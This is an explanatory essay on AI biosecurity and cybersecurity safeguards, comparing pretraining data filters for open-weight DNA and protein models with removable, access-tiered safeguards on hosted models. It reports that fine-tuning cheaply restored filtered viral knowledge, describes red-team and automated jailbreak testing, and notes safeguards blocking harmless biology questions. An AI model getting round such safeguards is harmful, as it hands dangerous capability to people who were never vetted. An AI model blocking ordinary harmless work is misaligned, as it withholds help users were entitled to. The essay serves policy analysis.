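Models of DNA and proteins don't take requests in ordinary language, so developers can't train them to refuse the way chatbots do. When developers publish the weights, leaving data on dangerous organisms out of the training set is one of the few safeguards available.

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, and its partners released Evo 2 in 2025 with its weights, code and training data. They had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from the training data, and reported that the model predicted those genomes poorly. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale released ESM3-open, a small version of its protein model, after filtering viral proteins and others of concern out of the training data and removing the model's ability to respond to keywords about viruses and toxins. It kept the larger versions on its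 own servers.

In both cases, the exclusion was part of the argument for an open release. Poor performance on viruses is good evidence of what the model can do as released, but much weaker evidence of what it could do after someone modifies it. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, fine-tuning restored the viral knowledge of the largest filtered protein model for less than $80 of computing. Black and colleagues' attack on Evo 2 was less successful. OpenAI based its decision about gpt-oss on the model's abilities after an attack, which is a better standard.

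### One model, two levels of safeguards

A company that hosts its model can leave dangerous knowledge in it and decide who can use that knowledge. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

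Anthropic began this arrangement in June with Fable 5. When a question triggered the safeguards, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and some of the questions that triggered the safeguards were harmless. The switch can make the product worse at ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent.

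Such safeguards are attractive mainly because the company can change them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's blocks on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology by about 85 percent, while still barring work in virology and toxicology. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also began letting users look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. It expected the cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt users of its coding product about 60 percent less often per session. If a pretraining filter had caused these blocks and interruptions, Anthropic would have had to train the model on the missing text.

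Removable safeguards also let a company sell the knowledge to customers who have a good use for it. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to chosen targets, a first step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of its designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 percent typical in the field. One target was a protein from the deadly Nipah virus, so a broad virology filter might have made the model worse at this medical task.

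OpenAI and Google restrict access to cybersecurity abilities in similar ways. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced abilities to a group of testers first, then to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google limits its Flash Cyber model to vetted defenders.

These restrictions wouldn't apply to someone who stole the weights. OpenAI encrypts its saved copies of Astra and has tightened access to them. A developer of an open-weight model can't vet the people who download it.

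### Evidence that a model can't, and evidence that it won't

A developer can defend a release by arguing that the model can't give dangerous help, or that it won't. The first argument is stronger when it is true, because the developer doesn't have to anticipate every way a user might ask. Inability is also easier to test when the model doesn't refuse, as OpenAI's results for Astra show. Astra refused often on some of the biology tests, so OpenAI scored each test twice, the second time counting every refusal as a correct answer.

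| Test | Ordinary score | Refusals counted as correct | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56 | 63 | 31 |
| Errors in published protocols | 41 | 45 | 54 |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 63 | 90 | 80 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48 | 63 | 36 |

On the third test, Astra scores below the expert threshold by one method and above it by the other. The methods differ in how they count the 16 of 60 questions that Astra refused or didn't fully answer. OpenAI used the higher score, which is the cautious choice, but the model's real ability could be anywhere between the two.

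Developers can no longer argue that their most capable models are safe because they lack dangerous abilities. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and has placed it at the top level, "Critical," in cybersecurity, a rating that means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Anthropic can't make this argument for Fable 5.2 either, because it offers the same model to approved customers under the name Mythos 5.2.

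Anthropic's evidence for Fable 5.1 comes from attempts to break its cybersecurity safeguards. Before release, it tested the safeguards itself, hired two outside organizations to attack them, and had the security company Gray Swan run automated attacks. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak that it considered critical. These results are useful for judging a hosted model but not an open-weight one, because users can run an open-weight model without the safeguards.

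### Should filtering be standard for open models?

O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as a promising layer of defense for open-weight models. The case for making it standard is that it works without the user's cooperation and added less than 1 percent to the computing needed to train their model. If tests just before release reveal a dangerous ability, it's too late to filter the training data, and the developer can only delay the release, suppress the ability or keep the weights private.

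A rule requiring developers to filter would probably achieve more than voluntary filtering. An attacker can choose any open model, so one developer's filter does little good if an equally capable unfiltered model is available. For example, despite Moonshot's cuts, someone who wanted the stronger hacking model could apparently download DeepSeek's. The rule would also have to specify what developers disclose, because "filtered for safety" could describe almost anything.

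Some researchers doubt that filtering is worth much. Wallace and colleagues found that it "did not lead to easy wins," and expect that safe open releases will eventually need other methods, such as models that resist fine-tuning toward dangerous tasks. They also want more investment in making society resilient to biological and cyber threats. Another worry is that companies will treat a filter as sufficient, although a filtered model can still use hazardous documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model adds little to a search tool, but this was more plausible before models could work alone for a day on research and software.

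Others fear the effect on legitimate research. Many hospitals and laboratories prefer open models because they can keep confidential data on their own computers, and OpenAI cites privacy and cost as reasons such models could matter for global health. Its results suggest that a model can remain useful for medicine after filtering. gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations. But that test doesn't cover research on dangerous pathogens, where filtering is likely to reduce a model's usefulness most. A virologist who needs the missing knowledge can apply to use a hosted model such as Mythos, but the company must accept the application and the laboratory must be willing to send its data to the company.
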